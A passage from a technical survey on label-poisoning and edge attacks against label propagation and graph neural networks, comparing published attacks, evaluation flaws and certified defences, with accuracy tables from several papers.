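In 2019, Bojchevski and Günnemann tested the certificate on two citation networks of about 3,000 papers each, with 20 labelled papers per class and α = 0.85. Many more nodes were safe when the attacker could only delete edges than when they could also add them. Nodes whose neighbours mostly belonged to their own class were the safest. Label propagation had clearly fewer certified nodes than π-PPNP, a neural network that computes class scores from each node's features and then spreads them with Π. Bojchevski and Günnemann attribute this to the features, which the attacker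 in this setting can't change. Lowering α made π-PPNP much more robust and reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%, presumably because distant nodes then have less influence.

Tao, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Immunization for Certifiable Robustness on Graphs*, give exact shares for the same network. Their attacker can add or delete edges, with a local budget of the node's degree minus 6 (or zero, if that is negative) and no global budget:

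| Certified nodes | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected graph | 48% | 13% | 27% |
| 1% of node pairs protected | 63% | 26% | 40% |

The 13% on Cora-ML is for a very strong attacker, who can change 24 edges at a node of degree 30 and do the same at every other well-connected node at once. It doesn't mean that changing a few edges would reverse the other 87% of predictions.

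The second row adds the defence of Tao and colleagues, who choose node pairs to protect in advance so that an attacker can neither add nor delete an edge between them. Their algorithm repeatedly selects the pair whose protection would most increase the sum of all nodes' worst-case margins. Cora-ML has nearly 4 million node pairs, so to protect 1% of them the defender would have to guard about 39,000 pairs in a graph with only 7,981 edges. Protection is easier to justify when the attacker can only delete edges. In that setting, guarding 5% of the edges, about 400 on Cora-ML, raised the certified share by 12% on Citeseer, 42% on Cora-ML and 65% on Reddit.

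All these guarantees assume that H is fixed. In label propagation, H consists of the seed labels, so the guarantees don't cover an attack that flips even one of them. Certificates for changed labels need a different argument. Graph size also limits Tao and colleagues' method, which uses the full matrix Π, with an entry for every pair of nodes. They cut their Reddit graph down to 3,069 posts to make it feasible.

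## Do the same weaknesses carry over to graph neural networks?

Label propagation uses a data point's features only to build the graph, if it uses them at all. A graph neural network also learns from the features. In a citation graph, the features might be the words in each paper, and the neural network learns from the labelled papers which words go with which subject.

The best-known type, the graph convolutional network (GCN), works in layers. Each layer does two things:

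1. Replace every node's features by a weighted average over the node and its neighbours.
2. Multiply the result by a matrix of learned weights and set negative values to zero.

The network averages over neighbors as label spreading does, except that every node also has an edge to itself. Unlike label spreading, it has learned weights, which training adjusts until the last layer's class scores agree with the seed labels.

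A false label therefore does harm in a graph neural network by changing the learned weights. These weights are the same for every node, so the label can alter predictions even in a part of the graph that has no path to the flipped seed. In label propagation, the seed's harmonic weight there would be zero. However, a node's own features can now provide evidence against a nearby false label.

### When training a network amounts to propagating labels

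Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Decoupled Graph Convolution Network and Label Propagation*, found a close link for networks that do all the learning first and all the averaging afterwards. The output of such a decoupled network is

P f(X)

where f is an ordinary neural network that turns each node's features into class probabilities, and P is a fixed propagation matrix. In the decoupled network APPNP, P approaches label spreading's matrix M, computed with the extra self-edges, as the number of averaging steps grows. The π-PPNP network in the last section is of this kind too.

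Let c be the class that seed j's label gives. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, seed j contributes −log Σ_i P_ji f_i(c), where f_i(c) is the probability of class c at node i. The gradient of this loss is

Σ_i w_ij ∇(−log f_i(c)), with w_ij = P_ji f_i(c) / Σ_q P_jq f_q(c)

Each term is the gradient for training f on node i as if node i had seed j's label. So the network in effect copies each seed label to the surrounding nodes as a pseudo-label, then trains f on all the copies, weighting each by w_ij.

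On the six-node graph, take P = (1 − α)(I − αD⁻¹W)⁻¹ with α = 0.5. Before training, when f gives both classes equal probability everywhere, the weights are:

| | a | u1 | u2 | u3 | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label of a | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Label of b | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Label of c | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

Suppose an attacker flips a's label to −1, but u1's features make the network give u1 only a 10% chance of being negative. The weight of the false label at u1 then drops from 0.32 to 0.08. Each row always sums to 1, so the lost weight goes to other nodes, and the weight at a itself rises from 0.61 to 0.81. If the network gave −1 a 10% chance at every node, the weights would not change. Dong and colleagues attribute the sensitivity of decoupled networks to false labels to this fixed total, because it makes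 a doubtful seed count as much as a reliable one.

The equivalence requires the cross-entropy loss and weights that the learner recomputes as f changes. It applies only to training, because the network averages once more, over the outputs of f, when it makes predictions. It doesn't apply to an ordinary GCN, which alternates averaging and learning. "Label propagation" here means multiplying the seed labels by P without hard clamping, so K is a different matrix.

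The class probabilities must also be computed before the averaging, whereas APPNP computes them afterwards. The order can change a prediction, although Dong and colleagues argue that it makes no difference to performance. For example, if three equally weighted nodes have scores of +10, −2 and −2, where a positive score favours the first of two classes, the average is +2, which favours the first class. Converting the scores to probabilities first gives 1.00, 0.12 and 0.12 for that class, which average 0.41 and favour the second.

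### Attacking the propagation instead of the network

Liu, Huang and Yi built their 2022 attack on this equivalence. Their attacker ignores the network and its training, and looks for labels that would do the most damage to a propagation step. The victim then trains whatever network they choose on the poisoned labels.

The attack numbers the classes 0, 1, 2 and so on, and measures damage as the squared distance between the propagated labels and the true or predicted ones. It then goes as follows:

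1. Compute the gradient of the damage with respect to every seed label.
2. Select the seeds with the top gradients, as many as the flip budget allows.
3. Start again from the clean labels and change the selected ones to the class with the highest number.
4. Repeat, using the poisoned labels to compute the next gradient. Two rounds are usually enough.

Renumbering the classes would change the attack, even though the class numbers are arbitrary. For the propagation step, Liu, Huang and Yi try a fixed number of averaging rounds, a PageRank-type matrix, and the harmonic solution on a graph made from the features with a Gaussian kernel. The last option doesn't require knowledge of the real graph, but the equivalence doesn't justify it because the victim's network averages over different edges.

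When the attacker uses the same matrix for the propagation step and for predicting the unknown labels, the clean error is zero, and so is the first gradient, just as in the regression attack with estimated labels. Unless the code rounds the predictions to whole classes, the attack picks seeds arbitrarily in the first round, and in the second it favours seeds that influence the same nodes as those picks. The tested combination that shows that features alone are enough uses the same matrix for both steps, so its success may come more from moving many labels into one class than from choosing seeds well.

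The main tests used three citation networks (Cora-ML, Citeseer and Pubmed) and a co-author network, with 2,110 to 19,717 nodes. The attack changed up to 50% of the seed labels. Liu, Huang and Yi report that it did more damage than random label changes and about as much as LafAK, a 2020 attack that replaces the GCN with a linear approximation. It also carried over to other types of graph neural network. When used against label propagation itself, on the rcv1 news articles, it beat both the greedy and the probabilistic search of Liu and colleagues. All these results are plotted as curves, without exact values.

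*Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs* (Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) reports accuracy on Cora-ML under the usual test conditions of the time. With 5% of the labels changed, accuracy was 78.7% after this attack and 80.0% after random changes. With 20% changed, it was 58.7% after this attack and 74.2% after random changes. LafAK reduced accuracy to 66.4% with 5% changed and 55.9% with 20% changed, so the claim that the two attacks are equally strong does not hold well when few labels are changed.

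### What was wrong with the tests

Lingam and colleagues found that these test conditions misrepresented the victim. They list six flaws in earlier studies:

- The validation set, the labelled nodes for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training, was much larger than the training set. On Cora-ML it had 500 nodes against 140.
- Studies gave no standard deviation over different choices of seeds.
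- They attacked only networks without a defence.
- They took equally many seeds from each class, although some classes are far more common.
- They trained on poisoned labels with default settings that others had tuned for clean ones.
- They left the validation labels clean.

Drawing the seeds at random weakened the attacks most, by up to 17 percentage points. Common classes then have more correct labels to offset the false ones. Trying just 20 combinations of settings also helped the victim model. With this tuning alone, the attack of Liu, Huang and Yi did no better than random changes at budgets of 5% and 15%.

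Poisoning the validation labels made every attack stronger. This setting is also more realistic, because a victim with clean validation labels could train on them instead. A GCN trained on only 20 clean labels per class reached 85.3% accuracy on Cora-ML.

The table gives accuracy on Cora-ML in per cent, before and after all the corrections. The last attack is Lingam and colleagues' own:

| Attack | Test | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
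|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LafAK | old | 66.4 | 67.3 | 58.9 | 55.9 | |
| LafAK | corrected | 76.4 | 74.0 | 67.5 | 63.5 | 52.8 |
| Probabilistic search (2019) | corrected | 80.5 | 76.4 | 68.8 | 63.1 | 57.6 |
| Linear surrogate | old | 66.8 | 60.8 | 53.9 | 49.1 | |
| Linear surrogate | corrected | 76.6 | 69.5 | 59.8 | 55.6 | 47.5 |

LafAK's effect fell by 7 to 10 points. *Pitfalls in Evaluating GNNs Under Label Poisoning Attacks*, a 2023 workshop paper by the same team, had reported a difference of up to 19.37% on this dataset.

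### A surrogate that is linear in the labels

The new attack averages the features over the graph twice and fits a linear model to them by least squares, with a penalty on large weights. This is a GCN without the step that sets negative values to zero. The fitted weights are linear in the seed labels, and so are the predictions:

predictions = QH

where H holds the seed labels, one column per class, and Q is fixed by the features and the graph. Q plays the part of the influence matrix K, except that its entries can be negative.

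Once the attacker has chosen a false class for each seed, they only need to sort the seeds to find the best ones to relabel. They rank each seed by the sum of its entries in Q over the nodes of its current class, minus the sum over the nodes of the false class, and relabel the seeds with the largest differences. As with column sums in label propagation, this lowers the total score of the true classes the most, but it may not lower the number of correct predictions the most.

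Lingam and colleagues got the best results by swapping labels only between two common classes. A wider search did worse, even though it gives the attacker more options, because it tends to exploit peculiarities of the linear model that the real network doesn't share. On average, the two-class attack also beat a more elaborate one that follows the victim's training step by step. But it did no better than LafAK at a budget of 5%, and small budgets are the realistic ones.

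Keeping the graph secret gives limited protection, as Liu, Huang and Yi also found. When the attacker knew only the features and linked each node to its 20 nearest neighbours, the attack still reduced accuracy on Cora-ML to 67.8% at a budget of 15% and 50.4% at 30%.

Results on other graphs are less consistent. On CoraFull, which has 70 classes, the attack of Liu, Huang and Yi cut accuracy to 31.7% at a budget of 30%, compared with 51.3% for random changes and 27.9% for the best linear surrogate. On ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, it did no better than random changes. On that network, the probabilistic search from 2019 cut accuracy to 60.6% at a budget of 3%, compared with 62.2% for the linear surrogate. At 5%, the linear surrogate was more effective, cutting accuracy to 48.2% compared with 55.6% for the search.

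Label propagation has also guided attacks that add fake nodes to the graph. In *Node Injection Attack Based on Label Propagation Against Graph Neural Network*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2024) use it to decide which existing nodes each fake node should connect to, and then generate the fake node's features. They report that their attack does more damage than the previous best injection attack.

The label attacks of 2024 were still in use as tests in October 2026, when *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* reran two of them. One uses the linear surrogate without the restriction to two classes. The other keeps the restriction and replaces the linear model with a formula for an infinitely wide GCN. These are the accuracies of an undefended GCN, in per cent:

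| | Clean | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, wide-network surrogate | 82.7 | 76.8 | 64.7 | 53.8 | 46.3 |
| Cora-ML, linear surrogate | 82.7 | 75.9 | 66.7 | 49.3 | 35.6 |
| Citeseer, wide-network surrogate | 74.1 | 74.0 | 67.2 | 36.8 | 33.2 |
| Citeseer, linear surrogate | 74.1 | 68.4 | 67.4 | 61.7 | 41.0 |

The damage is about as large as in 2024. Restricting the attacker to two classes no longer seems to make the attack more harmful in general, since the unrestricted attack did more harm on Cora-ML at the larger budgets.

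### Is propagation to blame, or the shortage of labels?

A network can be fragile without any propagation if it learns from very few labels. Lingam and colleagues tried every possible single-label flip on a 93-node subgraph of Cora-ML with 19 training labels. The worst flip, which changed about 5% of the training labels, lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81% to 64%.

The best evidence on this point comes from *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, which compares GCNs with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network that sees each node's features and ignores the graph. The comparison doesn't depend on how good an attack is, because it gives the share of predictions that survive the worst possible set of flips:

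| Labels flipped | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, GCN | 86.4 | 55.6 | 46.8 |
| Cora-ML, MLP | 66.0 | 44.0 | 40.0 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 65.6 | 50.0 | 41.6 |
| Citeseer, MLP | 65.2 | 43.2 | 41.2 |
| Synthetic graph, GCN | 85.7 | 67.0 | 48.0 |
| Synthetic graph, MLP | 76.1 | 50.7 | 43.8 |

On Cora-ML, flipping 5% of the labels means flipping one label out of 20. That one flip can change a third of the predictions of an MLP, which doesn't use the graph's edges, but only about 14% of the GCN's. Giving the graph more weight made the network more robust at small and medium attack budgets but less robust at large ones.

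These 2024 results cover infinitely wide networks and two-class versions of the datasets, with 50 test nodes on the real graphs. Some of the gaps are within the variation between runs. The MLP was also less accurate on clean labels, so part of its fragility may come from having learned less. The worst case can differ from the effect of a particular attack. By this worst-case measure, a linear network is more robust than an ordinary GCN, whereas Liu, Huang and Yi found linear networks more vulnerable to their attack.

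At large budgets, too, much of the damage does not depend on propagation. With 20 seeds in each of Cora-ML's seven classes, a budget of 15% is 21 labels, enough to relabel every seed in one class as another. Any classifier trained on those labels would get that class wrong. At this budget, Lingam and colleagues' attack mainly caused confusion between the two classes whose labels it swapped.

A shortage of labels can't fully explain the vulnerability, though. In Lingam and colleagues' experiment on ogbn-arxiv, more than half of all nodes had training labels, yet an attack that changed 5% of those labels, about 4,500, cut accuracy to 48.2%, compared with 66.9% for random changes. The 2026 rerun found a drop of under 3 points at the same budget, but it attacked pieces of the graph separately, which probably weakened the attack. Neither study ran an MLP on this graph, so it's unclear whether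 propagation is the reason.

This evidence tentatively suggests that the shortage of labels accounts for most of the fragility of graph neural networks at small budgets, and that averaging over a graph in which neighbours mostly share a class reduces that fragility. This conclusion doesn't extend to label propagation, which has no features to rely on.

A decoupled network would allow a cleaner test. With P = (1 − α)(I − αS)⁻¹, setting α to 0 turns off the averaging and leaves an MLP, and raising α increases the averaging over the graph without changing the size of f. An experimenter could vary α and the number of labels independently, attack each version with label flips chosen for it, and report clean accuracy as well. Repeating the test with randomly rewired edges would show whether any protection comes from the averaging itself or from the information the edges carry about the classes.

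The location of the errors would also help identify their cause. If propagation is responsible, the errors should cluster within a few edges of the flipped seeds. If the false labels have mainly distorted the learned weights, the errors should fall on nodes with features similar to those of the flipped seeds, anywhere in the graph.

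## Which defences help, and what can be proved?

A defender can check the labels, change the learner so that false labels do less harm, or prove that an attack would not change certain predictions.

### Checking the most influential seeds

A team with thousands of seeds has to decide which labels to check first. In 2022, Franci and colleagues let an attacker flip the labels of the seeds with the highest major influence range (MIR), the number of nodes whose direct vote a seed determines. They then corrected labels in the same order. Correcting a third as many labels as the attacker had flipped roughly halved the damage. Labelling the same number of new points instead lowered the error rate by less than 15% on average.

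Correcting a false label helps more than adding a new true one because it replaces the false label with a true one where the false label had the most influence. A new label adds correct information elsewhere but leaves the false label in place.

But this test suits the defender unusually well. MIR depends on the features and on which points are seeds, not on the labels, so the attacker and the defender calculate the same ranking and every check finds a false label. We can estimate the effect from the earlier MNIST attack, in which flipping 32 labels caused an error rate of 16% and flipping 130 caused 44%. If the damage from separate flips adds up, a power-law curve through these points attributes about 7 percentage points of error to the first 11 flips. Checking the top 11 seeds would then leave an error rate of about 9%, which fits the published result. An attacker who expects those checks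 can flip the next 32 seeds instead. On the same curve, this causes an error rate of about 12%, so the checks prevent less than a quarter of the damage.

A defender who knows the influence matrix K can choose checks that work against any ranking. Suppose an expert confirms a's label in the six-node graph. The attacker can still flip b, which only raises the predictions, or c, which lowers the prediction at u1 from 10/12 to 8/12. The prediction at u1 is therefore safe. Confirming c's label as well leaves only b to flip, so two checks protect all three predictions.

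### Relaxing the tie to individual labels

When nobody can check the labels, the victim can try a learner that depends less on each of them. Robertson, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Learning via p-Conductances*, require only that the two classes differ on average. Let μ be a vector that divides a total weight of 1 equally among the positive seeds, and let ν do the same for the negative seeds. Their method, p-conductance learning, finds the node values φ that minimise

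Σ W_ij |φ_i − φ_j|^p, subject to φ'(μ − ν) = 1

with the sum over all edges. Under this constraint, the average value at the positive seeds must be 1 higher than the average at the negative seeds, but no single seed has to take a particular value. The user then subtracts the mean of φ and reads off the signs.

For p = 2, the six-node graph gives these values:

| a (+1) | u1 | u2 | u3 | b (−1) | c (+1) |
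|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7/15 | 5/15 | 1/15 | −3/15 | −11/15 | 1/15 |

Seeds a and c have the same label, but c ends up close to 0 because its only neighbour, u3, is also b's neighbour.

With two classes and p = 2, p-conductance learning is almost the same as Poisson learning, which feeds a current of y_j − ȳ into the graph at each seed. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative seeds, these currents equal μ − ν multiplied by 2n₊n₋/(n₊ + n₋). The two solutions therefore differ only by a positive factor and in their zero level. Poisson learning sets the degree-weighted mean to 0, while p-conductance learning sets the plain mean to 0. On the example graph, the different zero level moves u2 from 0 to slightly above it. Flipping a's label still reverses all three unlabelled predictions, so the relaxed constraint alone gives no more protection than Poisson learning.

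Other values of p change the shape of the solution. At p = 1 the method looks for a cheap set of edges to cut, and most differences between neighbours are then zero. Accuracy on the Cora citation network, with correct labels, was as follows, in per cent:

| Labels per class | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label propagation | 21.8 | 66.9 | 81.8 |
| Poisson learning | 57.4 | 71.6 | 76.0 |
| p-conductance, p = 1 | 22.9 | 21.3 | 35.6 |
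| p-conductance, p = 2 | 58.9 | 72.2 | 75.2 |
| p-conductance, p = ∞ | 44.3 | 63.7 | 73.7 |
| p-conductance, p = 2, class sizes known | 63.1 | 77.9 | 82.9 |

#### How far can false labels move the solution?

For p = 2, Robertson and colleagues give a limit. Leave out the final scaling, which doesn't affect the signs, and write the solution as ψ = L⁺(μ − ν), where L⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the Laplacian (its inverse on vectors that sum to zero). If false labels change μ − ν by η, then ψ changes by a length of at most

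‖η‖ / λ

where λ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of L. This eigenvalue is large when many strong edges connect every part of the graph to the rest. It is close to zero when the graph almost falls into two pieces, which is often the case when the classes form clear clusters.

In a graph with two clusters of 500 nodes each, strong edges inside them and one edge of weight 0.01 between them, λ is about 0.00004. With 25 correctly labelled seeds per cluster, the clusters' values differ by 100 and ψ has length 1,581. If an attacker flips one label in each cluster, the limit allows ψ to change by a length of 2,828, enough to reverse every prediction. The gap between the clusters actually shrinks only from 100 to 92 and nearly all predictions survive, so the limit is correct but too loose to give a useful guarantee in this case.

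#### The diffusion step

Robertson and colleagues also blur the labels before solving. They multiply μ − ν by e^(−tL), which spreads each label over nearby nodes as heat would spread in a time t. Label propagation can't use such labels, since every node then has a small share of a label and there is nothing left to fill in. With the diffusion step, the distance from the clean solution is at most

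t‖μ − ν‖ + e^(−tλ) ‖η‖ / λ

The first term is the error from blurring the correct labels, and the second is the effect of the false ones, which shrinks as t grows. For a small t, the sum is below the old limit only if ‖η‖ is larger than ‖μ − ν‖. When both classes have the same number of seeds, this requires more than a quarter of the labels to be false.

With 25 seeds per class, the attacker would have to flip at least 13 labels. With two flips, ‖η‖ is only 0.4 times ‖μ − ν‖, so diffusion makes the guaranteed limit worse. The theory therefore doesn't support using diffusion against the small attacks that do so much damage to label propagation. Diffusion may still help in practice, and Robertson and colleagues report that it improved accuracy on clean labels too.

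The false labels in the tests were random, not chosen by an attacker. On CIFAR-10, with 40% of the labels changed to a random wrong class, p-conductance learning was 3.8% more accurate than Poisson learning. The gain depended on diffusion, which helped Poisson learning less.

Randomly corrupting 40% of the labels is much milder than it sounds. The diffusion tests of p-conductance learning used 10 labels per class, so each class kept 6 correct labels on average, and the other 4 were scattered over nine wrong classes. The correct label was still by far the most common among each class's seeds. An attacker able to change 40 labels could instead relabel 6 of the 10 seeds in each of six classes, giving all 6 the same wrong label, so that the correct labels would be a minority in those classes. The tests did not cover how p-conductance learning would handle such an attack.

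### An exact certificate for very wide networks

Empirical defences can fail against a better attack, so some researchers try to prove that no attack within a given budget can succeed. For label propagation, sorting the harmonic weights gives such a proof for one node. This is harder for a neural network because each set of label flips leads to a different training run, and there are too many sets to try them all.

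*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* avoids this by letting the width of the network's layers grow to infinity. Training then depends on the network only through a fixed matrix Q, the neural tangent kernel. Its entry Q_ij measures how far a small training step on node j moves the output at node i. (Formally, it is the inner product of the two outputs' gradients with respect to the network's weights, averaged over random starting weights.) With a suitable loss, the trained network gives node t the sign of

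Σ_j y_j α_j Q_tj

with the sum over the seeds. This is the prediction of a support vector machine. It resembles the vote in label propagation, with α_j Q_tj in place of the harmonic weight K_tj. But training chooses each α_j, between 0 and a constant C, and the choice depends on all the labels. One flip can therefore change the weight of every seed, and a simple sort no longer finds the smallest attack.

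The exception is when C is so small that C Σ_j |Q_ij| is below 1 for every seed i. Training then sets every α_j to C whatever the labels are, so the prediction is linear in the labels and sorting works as it does for label propagation.

In general, the certificate turns the attacker's problem into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The construction has four steps:

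1. Replace "train on the flipped labels" by the equations and inequalities that hold exactly when the α_j are optimal.
2. Replace each product y_jα_j by a new variable. Since y_j is either +1 or −1, a few linear inequalities force this variable to the right value.
3. Use variables that must be 0 or 1 to handle the remaining either-or conditions, for example that either α_j or a certain multiplier must be zero.
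4. Minimise the margin at the target node over all permitted flips.

If the minimum is positive, no attack within the budget can change the prediction. Otherwise the solver returns flips that change it or produce a tie. These steps use no approximations, so the answer is exact for the infinitely wide network. A network of ordinary width behaves almost the same with high probability, but the known error bounds contain constants that nobody has worked out, so they don't certify a particular real network.

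#### What sizes can it handle?

The program needs three 0-or-1 variables per seed, and its running time can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Most of the 2024 experiments had two classes with 10 seeds each. With that many seeds, certifying one node of the two-class Cora-ML graph took between a few seconds and a few minutes. The collective version adds a variable for each test node and finds the largest number of predictions that one set of flips can change. With 50 test nodes, it took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days in rare cases.

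More classes make the program larger. On Citeseer, with six classes and 120 seeds, certifying one node took up to half an hour. On Cora-ML with all seven classes, the exact version was too slow, partly because the networks there worked best with larger values of C. A simplified version took about 20 minutes per node, and on Citeseer its results were almost identical to the exact ones.

#### What the certificate found

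An attacker may need to flip very few seed labels. On Citeseer with all six classes, a GCN classified 66% of test nodes correctly, but only 10.7% were both correct and safe from a single flip among the 120 labels. Removing the step that sets negative values to zero raised that share to 35.3%. Each node was assessed separately, so these figures don't mean that one flip can lower accuracy to 10.7%.

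On two-class Cora-ML, with 20% of the labels flipped, no node was safe when each was considered separately. But no single set of flips could change every prediction, and the collective certificate guaranteed that more than 40% would stay the same.

No network type was the most robust on every graph. Guarantees were stronger at small and medium budgets when the graph was denser or neighbours more often shared a class. Adding layers to networks with skip connections (shortcuts past some layers) didn't make them more robust and sometimes made them less robust.

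The collective certificate also showed an unexpected plateau. For a GCN on two-class Cora-ML, the guaranteed share of surviving predictions fell steeply at small budgets, as we saw, and then levelled off:

| Labels flipped | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving predictions | 46.8% | 43.6% | 43.6% | 41.6% | 8.4% |

The cause is unknown. One possibility is the effect that limits attacks on the degree-weighted label mean, which stop causing new errors once nearly every node is in one class. This would also fit the plateau seen in a network without a graph. One test would be to check whether the worst sets of flips at 20% to 30% all go in one direction, and whether the surviving nodes all share a class.

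### Splitting the labels and taking a vote

Another kind of certificate limits in advance how much any one label can affect a prediction. Levine and Feizi introduced this approach, called deep partition aggregation, for images in 2021. The learner divides the labels into k groups, trains a separate classifier on each group, and combines their predictions by vote. Each label belongs to only one group, so flipping it can change at most one vote.

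If the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the prediction withstands (n₁ − n₂)/2 flips, rounded down (ties can reduce this slightly). With 60 votes against 15, it withstands 22 flips. The maximum for k groups is k/2, so a strong guarantee needs many groups.

Suppose all three seeds in the six-node graph have label +1. In label propagation, flipping seed a alone would still reverse the prediction for u1. If each seed instead forms its own group, each group's classifier gives its seed's label to every node. One flip then leaves a 2-to-1 vote for +1, so no prediction changes. The drawback is that every node gets the same prediction, because a classifier with only one label can't tell two classes apart.

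#### Why plain splitting fails on graphs

Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, show that splitting the labels into groups greatly reduces accuracy on ordinary graph datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 labelled images, so even 1,000 groups have 50 labels each, and the vote gives a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 flips, meaning that half the test points are both correctly classified and provably safe. Cora-ML has only 2,810 nodes. With 843 of them labelled and split into 80 groups, each group gets about 10 labels for seven classes. If the classes were equally common, any given class would be missing from about a fifth of the groups. The vote's accuracy fell to about 40%, compared with 79% for one GCN trained on all the labels.

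To guard against edge changes, the method must also divide the edges into groups, and they run out even faster. Dividing Cora-ML's 7,981 edges into 800 groups leaves about 10 edges per group, so almost no node has a neighbour in each group. With more than about 30 groups, the vote was less accurate than an MLP, which ignores the edges.

#### Pseudo-labels and synthetic edges

Gosch and colleagues fill the gaps with data that each group generates for itself. For labels, every group has the full graph but only its own seeds, and it proceeds as follows:

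1. Run label spreading from the group's seeds, with α = 0.9. (Gosch and colleagues call this step label propagation.)
2. For each class, add the 50 nodes with the highest scores as pseudo-labels.
3. Train a graph neural network on the enlarged set, and add its 50 most confident predictions per class.
4. Train the final network, which casts the group's vote.

On Cora-ML, about 10 real labels lead to several hundred pseudo-labels. Label spreading comes first because it can use the graph without any training, while a network trained on 10 labels predicts poorly. One or 10 pseudo-labels per class were too few, and 600 or more introduced too many mistakes.

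For edges, each group first trains a network on its few edges. It then links pairs of nodes that the network confidently assigns to the same class, and trains a second network on the enlarged graph. The new edges can outnumber those of the original graph many times over.

The extra labels raised the vote's accuracy to between 70% and 80% in most tests, and the guarantees improved with it. Gosch and colleagues also compared their method with the exact certificate on two-class Cora-ML. The certified accuracies were, in per cent:

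| Labels flipped | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Vote with pseudo-labels | 66.5 ± 17.8 | 36.2 ± 1.4 |
| Exact certificate | 68.7 ± 6.8 | 32.6 ± 2.0 |

A vote among several networks can beat an exact certificate because the two methods certify different classifiers. The exact certificate gives the true worst case for a single, infinitely wide network, and a vote can be more robust than that network. At 5%, the vote's results varied so much between runs that the comparison is weak evidence.

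The vote can certify at most half as many flips as there are groups, a limit that is easy to miss when the budget is given as a percentage. With 843 labels, 5% is 42 flips, but 80 groups can certify at most 40, so even a unanimous vote would have no guarantee at that budget. On PubMed, with 5,915 labels and 500 groups, the limit is 250 flips, or about 4%. The vote handles far more labels than the exact certificate, but it mainly protects against attackers who change a small share of them.

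Edge guarantees have to be compared with those of an MLP, since it keeps its full accuracy under any edge attack. Gosch and colleagues report these accuracies without an attack, in per cent:

| | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 74.0 | 70.4 | 67.8 | 73.1 |
| GCN | 78.8 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 83.7 |
| APPNP | 85.1 | 72.3 | 83.4 | 87.5 |

On Cora-ML, a GCN gains less than 5 points from the edges, so an edge certificate for it has little room to improve on the MLP. On CiteSeer, the MLP is more accurate than the GCN even without an attack, so a victim worried only about edge changes could ignore the edges. PubMed leaves more room for improvement, and the method beat the MLP on both PubMed and Cora-ML.

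Certifying predictions against label and edge changes together is even harder. On the smaller graphs, Gosch and colleagues could use only about 10 groups, and almost no predictions were provably safe from even one changed label or edge. All versions also need neighbours that mostly share a class. In tests on synthetic graphs, they began to help when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class.

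It is unclear how much the guarantees understate the real robustness. Gosch and colleagues tried edge changes designed against a single GCN, and these barely affected the vote. An attack designed for the vote might do better, but nobody has yet built one for graphs.

### Can pseudo-labels carry poison into the defence?

Within a group, false labels can have a severe effect. A group with 10 seeds on Cora-ML has a label rate of about 0.4%, and one false label is a tenth of the labels it starts with. Label spreading can pass that label to dozens of nodes, and the network then trains on them as if they were correct. If the false seed is the only one in its region, the group has no other seed there to counteract it.

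Pseudo-labels don't weaken the guarantee as long as each group creates them from its own seeds and never shares them. The guarantee already counts a group with even one false label as a lost vote, whatever its network does.

The proof depends on this separation. Suppose a user first ran label propagation on all 843 seeds of Cora-ML and then divided the output among 80 groups. Flipping one seed's label could put wrong labels into every group and change all 80 votes. The user could still calculate a margin, but it would not prove that the prediction withstands any flips.

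The attacker must also be unable to change which group each label is assigned to. Gosch and colleagues assign each label by a hash of its node's features, a number that depends only on those features, so flipping a label can't move it or any other label to another group. An attacker who can change features could move labels between groups, and the certificate doesn't cover that. The version for edge attacks gives every group all the labels, so it offers no protection if even one label is false.

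Pseudo-labels can still harm accuracy without breaking the guarantee. If label spreading makes the same mistake in most groups, the vote will be wrong by a wide margin, and the certificate will prove only that an attacker can't change the wrong prediction. Certified accuracy is therefore more informative than the share of predictions that can't change.

### What each guarantee covers

The certificates apply to different learners and different attacks:

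| Certificate | Learner | Attacker may change | Counts nodes | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted harmonic weights | Label propagation | Seed labels | One at a time | Yes |
| PageRank certificate | Softly clamped propagation and π-PPNP | Edges | One at a time | Yes, for local budgets |
| *Exact Certification* | Infinitely wide network | Seed labels | One at a time or together | Yes |
| Gosch and colleagues | Vote of many networks | Labels, edges or both | One at a time | No, a lower limit |

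These certificates are not interchangeable. A victim who runs plain label propagation gets no guarantee from a proof about a vote of 80 networks, even if both use the same graph and seeds. To benefit from the vote, the victim has to switch to it, train all the networks and accept any loss of accuracy. Training is practical for labels, since each group took about 41 seconds on one graphics card even on the large ogbn-arxiv network. The synthetic edges required too much computation at that size.

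The table has no collective certificate for label propagation, although one should be much easier to compute than for a network. The matrix K stays fixed when labels change, so the program needs no training conditions, only a 0-or-1 variable for each seed (flipped or not) and for each node (reversed or not). If the exact program is too slow, the victim can let the variables take fractional values. The result is then an upper bound on the number of reversed predictions, so it is still a valid guarantee. For 50 seeds and two flips, the program is unnecessary because a laptop can try every attack and report the worst.
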